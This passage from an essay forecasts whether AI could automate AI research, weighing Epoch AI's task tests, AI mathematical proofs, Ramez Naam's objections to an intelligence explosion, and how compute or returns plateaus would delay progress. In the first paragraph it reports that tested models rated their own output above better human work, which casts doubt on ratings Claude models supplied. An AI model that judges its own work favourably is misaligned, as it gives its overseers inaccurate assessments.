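These were the models of early 2026, but Epoch AI found similar weaknesses in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and people graded the results. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. Epoch AI's staff study AI but don't build frontier models, so the test is only indirect evidence of how well AI would invent a training method. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's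 26 percent, since Claude models supplied those ratings.

AI's mathematical proofs of 2026 show that it can find new ideas. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Claude was far ahead of him by the end.

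A computer can check every step of such a proof, so AI can try a huge number of approaches and discard those that fail. AI research is rarely so easy to check. The Redwood Research essay estimates that most of it needs either expensive experiments or good judgement about what to try and what the results mean. The exceptions include writing faster code, building internal tools and testing prompts.

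The proofs are therefore good evidence that AI could find improvements that show up in small experiments. They are weaker evidence that it could find the next advance like reasoning training, which works only on models that can already solve some of the problems they are trained on. An AI that tried reasoning training too early would have seen it fail on a small model, and might have needed a person's judgement, or equally good judgement of its own, to try it again on a larger one.

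### Naam's objections

The futurist Ramez Naam expects very fast progress but no intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure of strength corresponds to *r*, then *r* is only 0.1 to 0.2. In that case, effective compute would grow about 1.6-fold a year during a compute slowdown with or without AI doing research, so it would barely shorten the plateau. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

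His case depends mainly on diminishing returns. Each increase in AI's ability speeds up research less than the last one did, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. AI may therefore have to keep getting better at research just to prevent a slowdown. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find that the price of each unit of progress has been rising. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

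The loop can be strong even if each doubling takes more research than the last, because *r* already accounts for that increase. In Eth and Davidson's accelerating example, the research needed rises by 50 percent with each doubling, but progress speeds up because the AI workforce grows by more than that. The dispute is therefore about how much faster research gets when AI improves. Naam believes the effect is small, because data from OpenAI show AI completing only short pieces of real research.

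In the spring, the Redwood Research essay estimated that AI's time horizon on typical tasks inside AI companies was a third to a half as long as on METR's tests, and that the gap wasn't growing quickly. If time horizons double every four months, AI would reach a given time horizon on real work four to six months after reaching it on the tests. Naam's later data from OpenAI suggest that the gap widened between June and October. If it keeps widening, AI could do very well on research benchmarks for years before it could run a research programme.

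In September Naam also argued that there was no sign of acceleration, which now looks wrong for Anthropic. But the evidence that research done by AI has sped up progress across the whole industry is still thin. The acceleration that Epoch AI had already found in April came from reasoning models, which people invented. METR's 1.4-fold estimate, which includes other companies, is much closer to Naam's view than its estimate for Anthropic alone.

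Patel replies to sceptics that AI research is like mathematics, because researchers can check whether a change improved a model. Noahpinion quotes his estimate that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work per week as a person, since AI works about ten times as fast and never stops. The estimate does not measure how many experiments the researcher could run. If an experiment takes a week on all of a company's chips, even a researcher who does 50 times as much work has to wait a week for the result. Patel's argument is strongest for improvements that AI can test quickly and on few chips, and he is probably right that there are many of them.

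### If the plateau comes first

If a plateau began before AI could do AI research, it would delay the AI that might end it. The length of the delay would depend on the type of plateau.

During a plateau in returns, companies would still have the models they had already built. If those models doubled the effective amount of research on new ideas, the median wait for a fundamental advance would fall from 6.9 years to 3.5. A tenfold increase would reduce it to about eight months. Evidence from 2026 makes a doubling plausible for coding and well-defined experiments, but not yet for ideas. The models' contribution would also stay roughly the same until someone found a way to improve them, so the speedup couldn't compound.

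Existing models could do more to shorten the time a new technique takes to produce results. Much of the 30 months between STaR and o1 probably went into creating practice problems and training software, and AI is already good at parts of that work. If AI halved a three-year development time, a short plateau might disappear, but a plateau that required a fundamental advance to end it would still last for years.

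During a compute plateau, models would keep improving, but more slowly. If progress slowed by a factor of 3.4 at the start of 2029, an AI able to do AI research that would otherwise have arrived at the end of 2029 would arrive in mid-2032. One due at the end of 2031 would arrive in early 2039. One due by the end of 2028 wouldn't be delayed, and could start looking for ways to end the plateau as soon as compute growth slowed.
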